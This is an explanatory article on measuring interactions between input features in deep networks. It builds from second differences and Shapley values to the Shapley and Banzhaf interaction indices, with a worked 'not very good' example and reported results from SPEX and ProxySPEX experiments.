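# Interactions Between Input Features in Deep Networks and How to Measure Them

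## What does it mean for input features to cooperate?

A deep neural network is a function, built from many layers of simple operations, that turns an input such as a sentence or a photograph into one or more numbers. A network that classifies film reviews, for example, turns the words of a review into a score for "positive". Training sets the network's parameters automatically, so nobody decides which words should matter. Much of the research in explainable AI is about working out afterwards how much each part of an input contributed to the output.

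A word's contribution to a network's score usually depends on the words around it. Researchers call this dependence an interaction. Because of it, the simplest explanation of the score, a list of one contribution per word that adds up to the total, is usually not exact. *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the sentence "he is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together mean a novice. Neither word has that meaning alone, and adding up their separate effects would give only the literal meaning, a hand that is green. If a network's score for "novice" rises only when both words are present, the rise is due to the pair.

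### Masking and the value function

An input feature is a unit of the input that an experimenter can keep or remove, such as a word, a sentence or a patch of an image. Papers also call it an "input variable" or a "player", a term from game theory. The choice of unit depends partly on how much computation it requires. In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021) divided photographs of 224 × 224 pixels into a 16 × 16 grid of patches because the computation was intractable for single pixels.

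A network that expects a full image cannot process one with a hole in it, so instead of deleting a feature, researchers usually mask it, replacing it with a stand-in called its baseline value. Deng and colleagues filled masked patches with the average pixel value over their images. Zhang and colleagues replaced a masked word's embedding (the vector that represents the word inside the network) with the vector the network uses for padding. These baseline values are conventions, and choosing different ones can change every number computed from them.

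The experimenter also needs a single number to track as the network's output. Deng and colleagues used the log-odds of the correct class, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives to that class. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, 2 to about 88%, and −1 to about 27%. Others use the raw score before the network converts it to a probability. The size of an interaction also depends on this choice of scale.

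Together these choices define the value function v(S), the network's output when only the features in the set S are kept and the rest are masked. For n features there are 2ⁿ such sets, so the three-word phrase "not very good" has eight values. The values in the table are invented for illustration, and v is the log-odds that a review is positive.

| Words kept | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −0.5 |
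| very | 0 |
| good | 2 |
| not, very | −0.5 |
| not, good | −1 |
| very, good | 3 |
| not, very, good | −0.5 |

### The second difference

Take "not" and "good" first, with "very" masked. Alone, "good" raises the output by 2. When "not" is already there, adding "good" moves the output from −0.5 to −1, a change of −0.5. The presence of "not" has therefore altered the contribution of "good" by −2.5. The general form of this calculation is the second difference of features i and j in a context S, where the context is the set of other features present:

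v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

For "not" and "good", the formula gives −1 − (−0.5) − 2 + 0 = −2.5. With "very" kept, it gives −0.5 − (−0.5) − 3 + 0 = −3. The interaction therefore depends on context, and giving a single number for the pair requires some way of averaging over contexts. The formula is symmetric in i and j, so "not" changes the effect of "good" by the same amount as "good" changes the effect of "not".

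A second difference of zero means that j adds the same amount whether or not i is present. If that holds for every pair in every context, the value function is additive: v(S) equals v(no features) plus one fixed amount for each feature in S. An additive network with the single-word values in the table would give "not very good" a score of −0.5 + 0 + 2 = 1.5, or about an 82% chance of a positive review. The phrase's score in the table is −0.5, or about a 38% chance. A second difference of zero in one context is not enough to establish additivity, because "not" and "very" have a second difference of 0 when "good" is masked but −0.5 when it is present.

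*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) describes interactions geometrically. If two features each take two values, the four combinations form the corners of a rectangle, and the output can be plotted as a height above each corner. The function is additive on those four points exactly when a plane passes through all four heights, and the second difference measures the departure from the plane. The paper's formal definition also covers larger groups. A function contains an interaction of a group of features if it cannot be written as a sum of functions, each of which leaves out one member of the group.

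Even very simple functions meet this definition. Tsang and colleagues use ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU, a standard component of deep networks, returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. If both inputs move from −1 to 1, the output is 2 when both are at 1 and 0 for the other three combinations, so the second difference is 2. If they move from 0 to 1 instead, the second difference is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the measured interaction depends on the particular input and baseline as well as on the function.

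### What the sign means

Two features interact positively when together they raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects. For example, "very" has no effect alone but adds 1 to the output when "good" is present, so the second difference is 3 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 1. The interaction is negative when the joint effect is less than the sum. The sign depends on the output being studied. If v were the log-odds of a negative review, every sign in the example would flip.

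Beyond this, papers interpret the sign differently. Zhang and colleagues call players with a positive interaction cooperative and those with a negative one adversarial. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) instead treats a positive index as complementarity and a negative one as redundancy. Each description fits some cases. "Not" and "good" contradict each other, and their second difference is −2.5. But two words of praise in a review can also have a negative second difference, even though they agree completely. If either word is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, their second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

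*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) makes this a general objection to Shapley-based interaction indices, which average second differences over contexts. A negative value does not show whether two features substitute for each other or one switches the other off. The four outputs behind each second difference can distinguish these cases, but only if we check how both features' contributions change. With "very" present, adding "not" reduces the contribution of "good" from 3 to 0, as adding a synonym might. But adding "good" strengthens the contribution of "not" from −0.5 to −3.5, whereas a redundant word would have lost its effect too.

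Positive values have the same problem when both features push the output down. "Bad" and "awful" each lower a sentiment score, and if together they lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects, the second difference is positive. Tsang and colleagues found this misleading in explanations meant for people, who expect two negative words to get a negative number. They proposed scoring a group by its whole effect instead, which is the output with only the group kept minus the output with everything masked. By this measure, "very" and "good" score 3, while their interaction is 1. Both numbers are legitimate, but only the second difference isolates the joint effect of the words from their separate effects.

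Negation ought to be visible as an interaction in a real network, and Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) argue in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that a sentiment model with no detectable negation interaction "needs fixing". They measured interactions in a convolutional network trained on film reviews, using a weighted average of second differences. In the sentence "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction that captures the negation was 0.778 of the total change in score. They also found a smaller interaction, at 0.1, for intensification, as in "both inspiring". They picked these sentences from about a hundred test examples because they found them interesting, so the results show that such interactions occur but not how common they are.

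### Interaction is not correlation

Two features are correlated when their values tend to go together in the data, and they interact when a function combines them non-additively. Either can occur without the other. For example, if the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ is applied to data in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal and average zero, the features are perfectly correlated but don't interact, because the model only adds them. For the input (1, 1), masking with a baseline of 0 gives f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

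The separation depends on how the absent feature gets its value. Instead of using a fixed baseline, one can average the model's output over the values that the missing features usually take, given those that are present. Knowing x₁ = 1 then implies x₂ = 1, so each feature alone already yields 2, and the second difference becomes 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2. The dependence in the data has produced a strong negative interaction for an additive model. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) describes a case with the same dependence in which this averaging makes the function x₁x₂ appear as −x₁x₂. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that averaging over a reference distribution and conditioning on the features present agree only when the features are independent.

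Interaction and redundancy are harder to separate when the question is about data rather than a given network. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how much of the variation in a target a set of features can explain. Longitude and latitude each predict house prices poorly, but together they predict them well because they specify a location. Closeness to the ocean is useful alone, but longitude and latitude can replace it. Interaction raises the features' joint predictive power above the sum of their individual predictive powers, and redundancy lowers it, so the two can cancel. In one of the paper's examples, the target is X₁ + X₂ + √6·X₁X₂, and the two features have a correlation of 0.5. Each feature alone explains half of the variance and both together explain all of it, as they would if the features were independent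 and the target were their sum.

Correlations in the training data can still affect how a model combines features. When Dhamdhere and colleagues examined a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) for house prices, most of the influential pairs of features behaved as substitutes. They conjectured that this was because the features were correlated. A second difference computed on such a forest measures how the forest combines its inputs, but not why it learned to combine them that way.

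### The Shapley value

Many explanations of networks do give each feature one number, and the most studied of these is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Put the features in a random order, add them one at a time, and note how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The average change over all orders is the Shapley value of i:

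φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering of the features (three words, for example, have six possible orders).

| Order of arrival | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
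| not, good, very | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| very, not, good | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| very, good, not | −3.5 | 0 | 3 |
| good, not, very | −3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| good, very, not | −3.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | −1.92 | 0.33 | 1.08 |

This is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the values to add up to v(all features) − v(no features), which here is −0.5. Symmetry requires two features that make the same difference in every context to receive the same value. The dummy axiom requires a feature that never changes the output to receive zero. Linearity requires that if one value function is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs.

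Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four, and the argument, which Sarpong and Commey retrace, also shows how the rule handles interactions. In a game that has value 1 when every member of a group T is present and 0 otherwise, features outside T are dummies and get nothing. Those inside are interchangeable, so they must split the 1 equally. Every value function that is zero for the empty set is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines the shares for all of these functions. The rule therefore divides a joint effect equally among the features that produce it. For f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of 0, each feature gets ½, the same as it would under the additive function ½x₁ + ½x₂.

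The Shapley values for "not very good" also obscure how the words interact. Of the −1.92 for "not", only −0.5 is the effect of the word alone. The other −1.42 comes from its combination with the other words, and the Shapley value does not show that "good" is the main word it interacts with. "Good" gets 1.08, although adding it to "not very" changes nothing and adding it to "not" lowers the output. An additive function with contributions of −1.92, 0.33 and 1.08 would have the same Shapley values, but its output for "very good" would be 1.42 instead of the 3 in the table.

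*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that the Shapley value suits additive models but is conceptually limited for others. The documentation of shapiq, a software package for computing interactions, gives a practical example in *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, which explains a predicted price of $454,000 for a house near San Francisco. Longitude and latitude both receive positive Shapley values. When the explanation also includes interactions between pairs of features, longitude keeps a large contribution of its own, but latitude's contribution comes entirely from its interaction with longitude.

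## Do deep networks use their input features jointly or one by one?

A list with one number per feature, such as Shapley values, fully describes a network's output only if the value function is additive. Whether real networks are close to additive is an empirical question, and second differences provide an exact test of additivity.

### The test for additivity

An additive value function has the form v(S) = c + (the sum of aᵢ over the features i in S), where c is the output with everything masked and each aᵢ is a fixed amount. All its second differences are zero. To see this, let A be the sum of the amounts for the features in a context S. The second difference of i and j is then

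(c + A + aᵢ + aⱼ) − (c + A + aᵢ) − (c + A + aⱼ) + (c + A) = 0

Conversely, if every second difference is zero in every context, v is additive. A second difference of zero means that i adds the same amount whether or not j is present. Any context can be built from the empty set by adding one feature at a time, and none of these additions changes the contribution of i, so i adds aᵢ = v(only i) − v(no features) in every context. Building S the same way adds aᵢ for each feature i in S, so v(S) equals v(no features) plus the sum of these amounts.

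Three words form three pairs with two contexts each, so the test involves six second differences. For "not very good", five of them are nonzero. A 100-word review has 4,950 pairs with 2⁹⁸ contexts each, which is too many to test in full. No realistic network would pass the test exactly anyway, so the practical question is how far the network departs from additivity.

### Why networks can combine features, and when they have to

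A layer that only computes weighted sums is additive. Replacing an input xᵢ with its baseline value bᵢ changes the sum by the weight times (xᵢ − bᵢ), whatever the other inputs are. A stack of such layers is also additive, because it computes another weighted sum. Deep networks can use their inputs jointly because they put nonlinear functions such as ReLU between the sums. Transformers, the architecture of most language models, also contain attention layers, which weight the information from each word by a factor that depends on the other words.

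Some tasks are impossible without interactions. The standard example is exclusive-or, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. The second difference is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Each feature raises the output in one context and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so the best additive approximation is the constant ½, which doesn't distinguish between any of the inputs. If xᵢ is 1 when feature i is present and 0 when it is masked, two ReLU units can compute the function exactly, as ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

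Negation has the same structure. A sentiment model should score "good" and "not bad" as positive, and "bad" and "not good" as negative. In an additive model, "not" contributes one fixed amount. That amount has to be negative to reverse "good" and positive to reverse "bad", so no additive model gets all four right.

A third case is questions that combine information from two documents. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, tested networks on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that each draw on several Wikipedia articles. One example, from their conference poster, is a question about which day of the week a magazine comes out. It identifies the magazine only as the one that nominated the actor George Rainsford for an award in 2017. The article on Rainsford names the TV Choice Awards, and the article on *TV Choice* gives the day, Tuesday, so a reader needs both to work out the answer.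 But a model could answer "Tuesday" without combining them, because it is the only weekday in the text or because the model learned the fact in training. A task that calls for combining inputs therefore doesn't prove that the network combines them, and researchers have to measure what the network does.

### How much can an additive function explain?

The usual measurement starts with a surrogate, a simpler function fitted to predict the network's outputs on masked inputs. An additive surrogate adds an offset and one coefficient for each feature that is kept. Sarpong and Commey note that several well-known explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, share this form but compute the coefficients differently. A surrogate with interactions also has terms for pairs or larger groups of features.

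The faithfulness of a surrogate is its R² on masked inputs:

R² = 1 − Σ(surrogate − v)² / Σ(v − average of v)²

A value of 1 means perfect prediction. A surrogate that always predicts the average output scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. If both sums run over all possible sets of kept features, the best additive surrogate can score below 1 only because of interactions, since v has no random noise.

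For "not very good", the least-squares additive surrogate over the eight sets has an offset of 0.5 and coefficients of −1.875 for "not", 0.375 for "very" and 1.125 for "good". Its R² is 0.70, and adding a term for each of the three pairs raises this to 0.998. So interactions account for 30% of the variance, nearly all of it through pairs. Despite its fairly high R², the additive surrogate gets the sign wrong for the full phrase, which is the input we wanted to explain. It predicts 0.125, while the value in the table is −0.5.

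An additive surrogate can also fit a purely joint function surprisingly well. Suppose the output is 1 when k features are all present and 0 otherwise. The best additive surrogate then has an R² of k/(2ᵏ − 1), which is 0.67 for two features and 0.43 for three. A model that can answer only when given both of two documents would look two-thirds additive by this measure.

### Faithfulness on real text

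Kang and colleagues measured R² on three tasks. The first was classifying the sentiment of 160 film reviews, mostly from IMDb, with a fine-tuned version of the small language model DistilBERT. They tracked its raw score for "positive". The other two tasks were HotpotQA and DROP, a reading test that requires operations such as counting and adding. For these they used 100 examples each and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and tracked a log-scale measure of how probable the model's original answer remained after masking. The features were words for sentiment and DROP and whole sentences for HotpotQA. They masked features by replacing them with a token for unknown words.

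For each input, they fitted the surrogates to about 16,000 to 43,000 masked versions and tested them on 10,000 new random masks. The additive values below come from a linear regression on uniformly random masks, which did at least as well as LIME in every group. The last column shows results for SPEX, an algorithm that searches for a small number of strong interactions without listing every possible group of features.

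| Task and feature | Number of features | R², additive | R², with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, words | 8–15 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| | 128–255 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| DROP, words | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| | 128–255 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| | 256–511 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| | 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
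| | 64–127 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The additive part is large for sentiment and much smaller for the question-answering tasks, which makes sense if many reviews contain words that are positive or negative on their own. Interactions improve the prediction in every group, by between 0.04 for DROP passages of 256 to 511 words and 0.49 for the shortest HotpotQA examples. Each sentiment group contains 20 reviews, so small differences between rows may not mean much. The poster gives slightly smaller gains for long reviews than the paper, from 0.19 down to 0.09 instead of 0.21 down to 0.12.

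Results on the shortest inputs show how large the interacting groups are. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, a different surrogate that includes every pair reaches an R² of 0.96, so pairs account for most of what the additive fit misses. For HotpotQA examples of 8 to 15 sentences, pairs bring R² only to 0.63. Adding groups of three raises it to 0.77, and adding groups of four raises it to 0.84. Some of this is expected for questions whose answers depend on two or three sentences appearing together.

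SHAP did far worse than the other additive methods in these tests, with an average R² of −17.31 for the longest reviews. This isn't evidence of enormous interactions, because Shapley values divide up the output for the full input, and their definition doesn't make them good predictors for random masks. The regression has the same additive form and scores 0.59 on those reviews, so a comparison with SHAP alone would greatly exaggerate the benefit of interactions.

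An additive surrogate might also fit poorly because it had too little data. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ProxySPEX* by varying the number of masks, from roughly 7,000 to 28,000 for a 400-word review. Their additive method was the LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that shrinks weak coefficients to zero. Its R² levelled off, while R² kept rising for ProxySPEX, a surrogate with interactions extracted from decision trees. We would expect this if the network is not additive, because an additive surrogate has only an offset and one coefficient per feature, and more data cannot help once it has estimated those accurately.

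Butler and colleagues used three datasets from the earlier study and added MS-COCO, which pairs photographs with captions. For MS-COCO, the network was CLIP, which scores how well an image and a text match, and the features were 48 image patches plus the words of the caption. The table shows how much higher ProxySPEX's R² was than the LASSO's.

| Task | Number of features | Gain with fewest masks | Gain with most masks |
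|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 256–512 words | 28% | 31% |
| DROP | 256–512 words | 14% | 19% |
| HotpotQA | 64–128 sentences | 11% | 26% |
| MS-COCO | 60–85 patches and words | 4% | 20% |

The average gain over the four tasks rises from 14% to 24%, in line with the paper's headline figure of about 15 to 25%. These appear to be relative gains rather than percentage points of variance. On HotpotQA, the plotted R² values reach only about 0.3, so a 26% gain there is an increase of less than 0.1 in R².

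That low R² also contrasts with the additive share of 0.53 that Kang and colleagues found for HotpotQA at about the same length. The later study used fewer masks per input, and its model is listed as a Llama with 8 billion parameters in the main text but as the 3-billion one in the appendix. The 0.53 therefore depends on the model and on how the experiment was run, not only on HotpotQA.

### Removal tests and human annotations

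R² averages over random masks, most of which remove about half of the input. A removal test stays closer to the original input. For each surrogate, the experimenter finds the r features whose removal the surrogate predicts will change the output most, masks them in the input, and measures the change in the network's output as a fraction of the original output.

Redundant features show why interactions should help find the words whose removal lowers the output most. Suppose either of two words is enough to raise the output by 1, and a third word independently adds 0.6. The best additive surrogate gives the redundant words 0.5 each, so it predicts that the best pair to remove is the third word and one redundant word, for a drop of 1.1. The real drop is only 0.6, because the other redundant word is still there. A surrogate with the interaction would predict that removing both redundant words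 is best, and this would lower the output by 1.

Both studies found this advantage in practice when they removed between three and seven features. Butler and colleagues report that removing the features ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those selected by additive methods. SPEX also beat the additive methods on longer inputs in the original study, but in the later one, with fewer masks, it beat the LASSO only on sentiment. Only the rankings of methods are really comparable between the studies, because removing features from DROP passages changed the output by less than 1.5% in the first and by more than 400% in the second.

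Replacing words with synonyms avoids the unnatural text that masking produces. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test on a changed version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track and there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered correctly only 8% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", but replacing them with words like "tram" made little difference. SPEX identified an interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever", and replacing all four brought the failure rate close to zero. This is good evidence that the SHAP explanation was incomplete, but weaker evidence for a four-way interaction, because replacing only "pulling" and "lever" might also have had a large effect. The test also used only one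 prompt.

In HotpotQA, people have marked the sentences needed to answer each question, so Kang and colleagues could also check the interactions against these marks. They took the ten strongest interactions found by each method and calculated what proportion of the sentences in them were marked. The proportion was 6 to 9 percentage points higher for SPEX than for two other interaction methods, depending on the number of masks. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

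But this comparison doesn't include an additive method, so it can't show that interactions identify the relevant sentences better than individual scores would. The recovery rates were also no higher than about 30%, and most of the sentences in the strongest interactions were not ones that people considered necessary. The network may have used them anyway, since the annotations only record which sentences a person needs.

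### Local patches and shuffled words

Some older results seem to suggest that deep networks use their input features one by one. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built classifiers that score small patches of an image separately and average the scores, ignoring where the patches are. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 87.6% of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They also found that parts of an image interact in similar ways in several ordinary image networks.

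In such a classifier, two pixels too far apart to share a patch have a second difference of zero in every context, because no term in the average depends on both. This holds for the raw class scores, but converting them to log-odds can create interactions between distant pixels, because the log-odds of a class also depend on a nonlinear function of all the other classes' scores.

Within a patch, however, the 1,089 pixels can interact in any way the network has learned, because each patch goes through a deep network with many nonlinear layers. A patch can contain an eye or a piece of fur, neither of which can be recognized one pixel at a time. The patches also overlap, so if an experimenter masks the image in 16 × 16 squares, neighbouring squares can interact too. The classifiers are therefore not additive in pixels, although they show that long-range interactions are unnecessary for much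 of ImageNet.

The success of a restricted model does not show that an unrestricted one works the same way. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions on 24 tabular datasets. In 35.4% of them, the two models' rankings of the features by SHAP value had a correlation below 0.5. Agreement was much weaker between linear and tree-based models than within either type, and a linear model cannot represent interactions. This preprint covers only tabular data, but the general point also holds for images and is a reason to measure a network's interactions directly.

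Evidence from text is similar. *Out of Order* (Pham et al., 2021) shuffled the words in the inputs of classifiers based on BERT, an early transformer. On many standard language tasks, 75% to 90% of the correct predictions stayed the same. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (Sinha et al., 2021) trained such models from scratch on sentences with shuffled words. After fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, the models were still highly accurate on many of them.

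A model can ignore word order without being additive. For example, if it lowers its score whenever "not" and "good" both occur, in any order, the two words interact. Sinha and colleagues attributed their models' success to higher-order statistics about which words occur together. Pham and colleagues' results are closer to evidence for additivity. They found that the contributions of individual words hardly changed after shuffling and that sentiment models relied on keywords, which fits the high additive R² for short reviews.

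### How large is the joint part?

Subtracting the additive R² in Kang and colleagues' results from 1 gives the share of variance due to interactions. For sentiment scores, this share is about 16% in reviews of 8 to 15 words and about 41% in those over 1,000 words. It is between 52% and 71% for words in DROP and between 47% and 62% for sentences in HotpotQA. These figures may be slightly too high for long inputs, where the regression has to estimate up to 2,000 coefficients. SPEX captured only part of this interaction, explaining 12 of the 41 percentage points in the longest reviews. The other 29 may come from many weak interactions or from strong ones that it missed.

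All of these shares are for networks with 3 billion parameters or fewer, much smaller than the leading models of 2026, and for inputs with about half of their features masked. They also depend on the choice of feature. If we treat "not good" as one unit, its separate effect is −1, which already includes the second difference of −2.5 between its two words. Similarly, the 47% to 62% for HotpotQA covers only interactions between sentences and excludes those between words within a sentence.

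## How is the interaction between two features measured?

R² measures how much of a network's behaviour comes from features acting jointly, but it doesn't identify which features interact. That requires a score for each pair. In an input of n features, a pair has 2ⁿ⁻² contexts, each with its own second difference. The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of these second differences.

### The formula

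For features i and j, the index is

I(i, j) = Σ ( t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)! ) · ( v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T) )

The sum runs over every context T, which is any set of features that contains neither i nor j, and t is the number of features in T. The fraction gives each context size the same total weight. There are (n − 2)! / (t! (n − t − 2)!) contexts of size t, and their weights add up to 1/(n − 1), whatever t is. Since t runs from 0 to n − 2, there are n − 1 sizes, so all the weights together add up to 1.

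In an input of 12 features, for example, each of the 11 context sizes gets a weight of 1/11, split equally among the contexts of that size. The empty context and the context with all ten other features are the only ones of their size, so each gets the full 1/11. The 252 contexts of size 5 get 1/2,772 each. The pair on its own and the pair in the complete input therefore count far more than the pair in any one half-masked input.

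These weights come from random orders, as the Shapley value's weights do. Dhamdhere and colleagues explain that one can fuse i and j into a single item, put all the items in a random order, and compute the second difference with the items before the pair as the context. The pair is equally likely to land in any of the n − 1 positions, so every context size is equally likely.

### The three pairs in "not very good"

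With three words, each pair has only two contexts, and each gets a weight of ½.

| Pair | Second difference, third word masked | Second difference, third word kept | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, good | −2.5 | −3 | −2.75 |
| very, good | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| not, very | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The −2.75 for "not" and "good" reflects the negation. "Good" raises the output by 2.5 on average without "not" but lowers it by 0.25 with "not", so the negation slightly more than cancels the effect of "good".

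"Very" and "good" have a positive index, but for a different reason in each context. Without "not", "very" strengthens the praise and raises the output from 2 ("good") to 3 ("very good"). With "not", it softens the criticism and raises the output from −1 ("not good") to −0.5 ("not very good").

"Not" and "very" interact only when "good" is present. In that case, "very" raises the output by 1 without "not" and by only 0.5 with it. The index of −0.25 is half of that difference, and calling it an effect of two words is a little misleading, since the interaction requires all three.

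Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) state in *Technical Note* that the indices of all the pairs containing a given feature always add up to the feature's contribution when added last minus its contribution when added first. For "not", the sum is −2.75 − 0.25 = −3. This matches the difference between what "not" contributes to "very good", −3.5, and what it contributes alone, −0.5.

The three indices sum to −2.25, but the full phrase changes the output by −0.5. The index doesn't satisfy efficiency, which is Dhamdhere and colleagues' main objection to it. Adding the Shapley values of the single words doesn't correct the total, because those values already include shares of the joint effects.

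### Equivalent definitions

The index also measures how much the Shapley value of i changes if j is always present instead of always absent. Fixing j either way leaves a game with n − 1 players, in which the Shapley value weights a context of t features by t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)!. Feature i adds v(T with i and j) − v(T with j) to a context T if j is present, and v(T with i) − v(T) if j is absent. These amounts differ by the second difference, so the two Shapley values differ by I(i, j).

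In the example, if "not" is always present, "good" adds −0.5 when "very" is masked and 0 when "very" is kept, so the Shapley value of "good" is −0.25. If "not" is always absent, "good" adds 2 or 3, and its Shapley value is 2.5. Adding "not" therefore changes the value by −2.75, as before.

One can also merge i and j into one player that is either wholly present or wholly absent. From this player's Shapley value, subtract the value of i in the game without j and the value of j in the game without i. All of these games have n − 1 players, so the weights match again, and each context contributes

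[v(T with i and j) − v(T)] − [v(T with i) − v(T)] − [v(T with j) − v(T)]

which simplifies to the second difference. Merged, "not" and "good" add −1 or −0.5, for a value of −0.75. Without "good", "not" has a value of −0.5, and without "not", "good" has a value of 2.5. The result is −0.75 + 0.5 − 2.5 = −2.75. This is the definition that Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, used for deep networks, where "green hand" would be one player.

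The words "always present" matter because the effect of "not" on the Shapley value of "good" is only about half the index if "not" is an ordinary player that arrives at a random time. The value of "good" is then 1.08, compared with 2.5 when "not" is removed from the game, a difference of −1.42. This difference is smaller than the index because "not" comes before "good" in only half of the orders. Explanations of the index as the change in a feature's value when another feature is masked are therefore easy to misread. Doubling the difference gives −2.83, which is the value of a rival measure from Marichal and Roubens's *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*.

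### Where the index came from

*Multilinear Extensions of Games* (Owen, 1972) extends value functions to features that are only partly present. The extension takes a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, is linear in each number, and equals v when every number is 0 or 1. If we treat each number as the probability of keeping that feature, independently of the others, the extension is the network's average output.

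Differentiating the extension with respect to the probabilities of i and j gives the average second difference of i and j over random contexts. If all the other features have the same probability p, a given context of t features occurs with probability pᵗ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²⁻ᵗ. Averaging this over all p from 0 to 1 gives t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)!, which is that context's weight in the Shapley interaction index.

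Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, credit the index for pairs to Owen's 1972 paper and say that Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it some twenty years later. Murofushi and Soneda were studying decisions with several criteria, where two criteria together can matter more or less than the sum of their individual contributions. They published their paper in Japanese in the proceedings of a 1993 symposium on fuzzy systems. According to Marichal and Roubens, Murofushi and Soneda borrowed concepts from multiattribute utility theory and interpreted the index as the average added value of putting i and j together.

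In 1999, Grabisch and Roubens's *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* gave axioms for the index and its extension to larger groups. They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had considered interaction in cooperative game theory before. They did cite Owen's paper, but as a source for the multilinear extension.

### The axioms

For a pair of features, the conditions of Grabisch and Roubens amount to the following:

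- *Linearity.* Indices add up when value functions do, as Shapley values do, and multiplying the output by a constant multiplies every index by it.
- *Dummy.* A feature that adds the same amount in every context has an index of zero with every other feature.
- *Symmetry.* Relabelling the features doesn't change the scores.
- *Recursion.* The index of i and j is the value of i with j always present, minus the value of i with j always absent.

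Linearity makes the index a weighted sum of the network's outputs. The dummy axiom requires these weights to follow the pattern of a second difference. For each context T, the outputs for T with both features and for T alone must have the same weight, and the outputs for T with only i and for T with only j must have the negative of that weight. Otherwise, the index could be nonzero for a pair in which one feature's contribution is fixed. By symmetry, the weight of a context can depend only on its size.

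Many formulas satisfy these three conditions, including one that uses only the second difference in the empty context. Adding the recursion condition leaves only one formula once we choose how to value a single feature. If we choose the Shapley value, that formula is the Shapley interaction index.

For pairs, though, the recursive axiom is the same as the "always present or always absent" definition. Anyone who accepts this axiom and the Shapley value has already accepted the index, so the uniqueness result is weaker support than it sounds. Fujimoto and colleagues call the axiom "rather technical" and tailor-made, and they point out that with it, the other axioms are needed only for single features.

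Their replacement applies to features that have no effect unless all of them are present. They propose that the interaction of such a group should equal the value the group would have if it were merged into one player. This condition is easier to accept on its own merits, because such features contribute only as a group. The same index is the only one that satisfies it along with efficiency for single features and several more general conditions.

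### The Banzhaf interaction index

The Banzhaf interaction index averages the same second differences but gives every context equal weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻². It extends the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power that averages a single feature's contributions in the same way. Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*, showed that the Banzhaf value is the derivative of his extension at the point where every probability is ½. For a pair, the index is the mixed second derivative at that point, so it measures the average interaction when each other feature is masked with probability ½, while the Shapley index averages over all masking rates.

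With three features, a pair has two contexts. The Shapley and Banzhaf indices both give each context a weight of 1/2, so their values for "not very good" are the same. With four features, a pair has four contexts. The Shapley index gives a weight of 1/3 to the empty context, 1/6 to each context with one other feature, and 1/3 to the context with both other features. The Banzhaf index gives each context a weight of 1/4.

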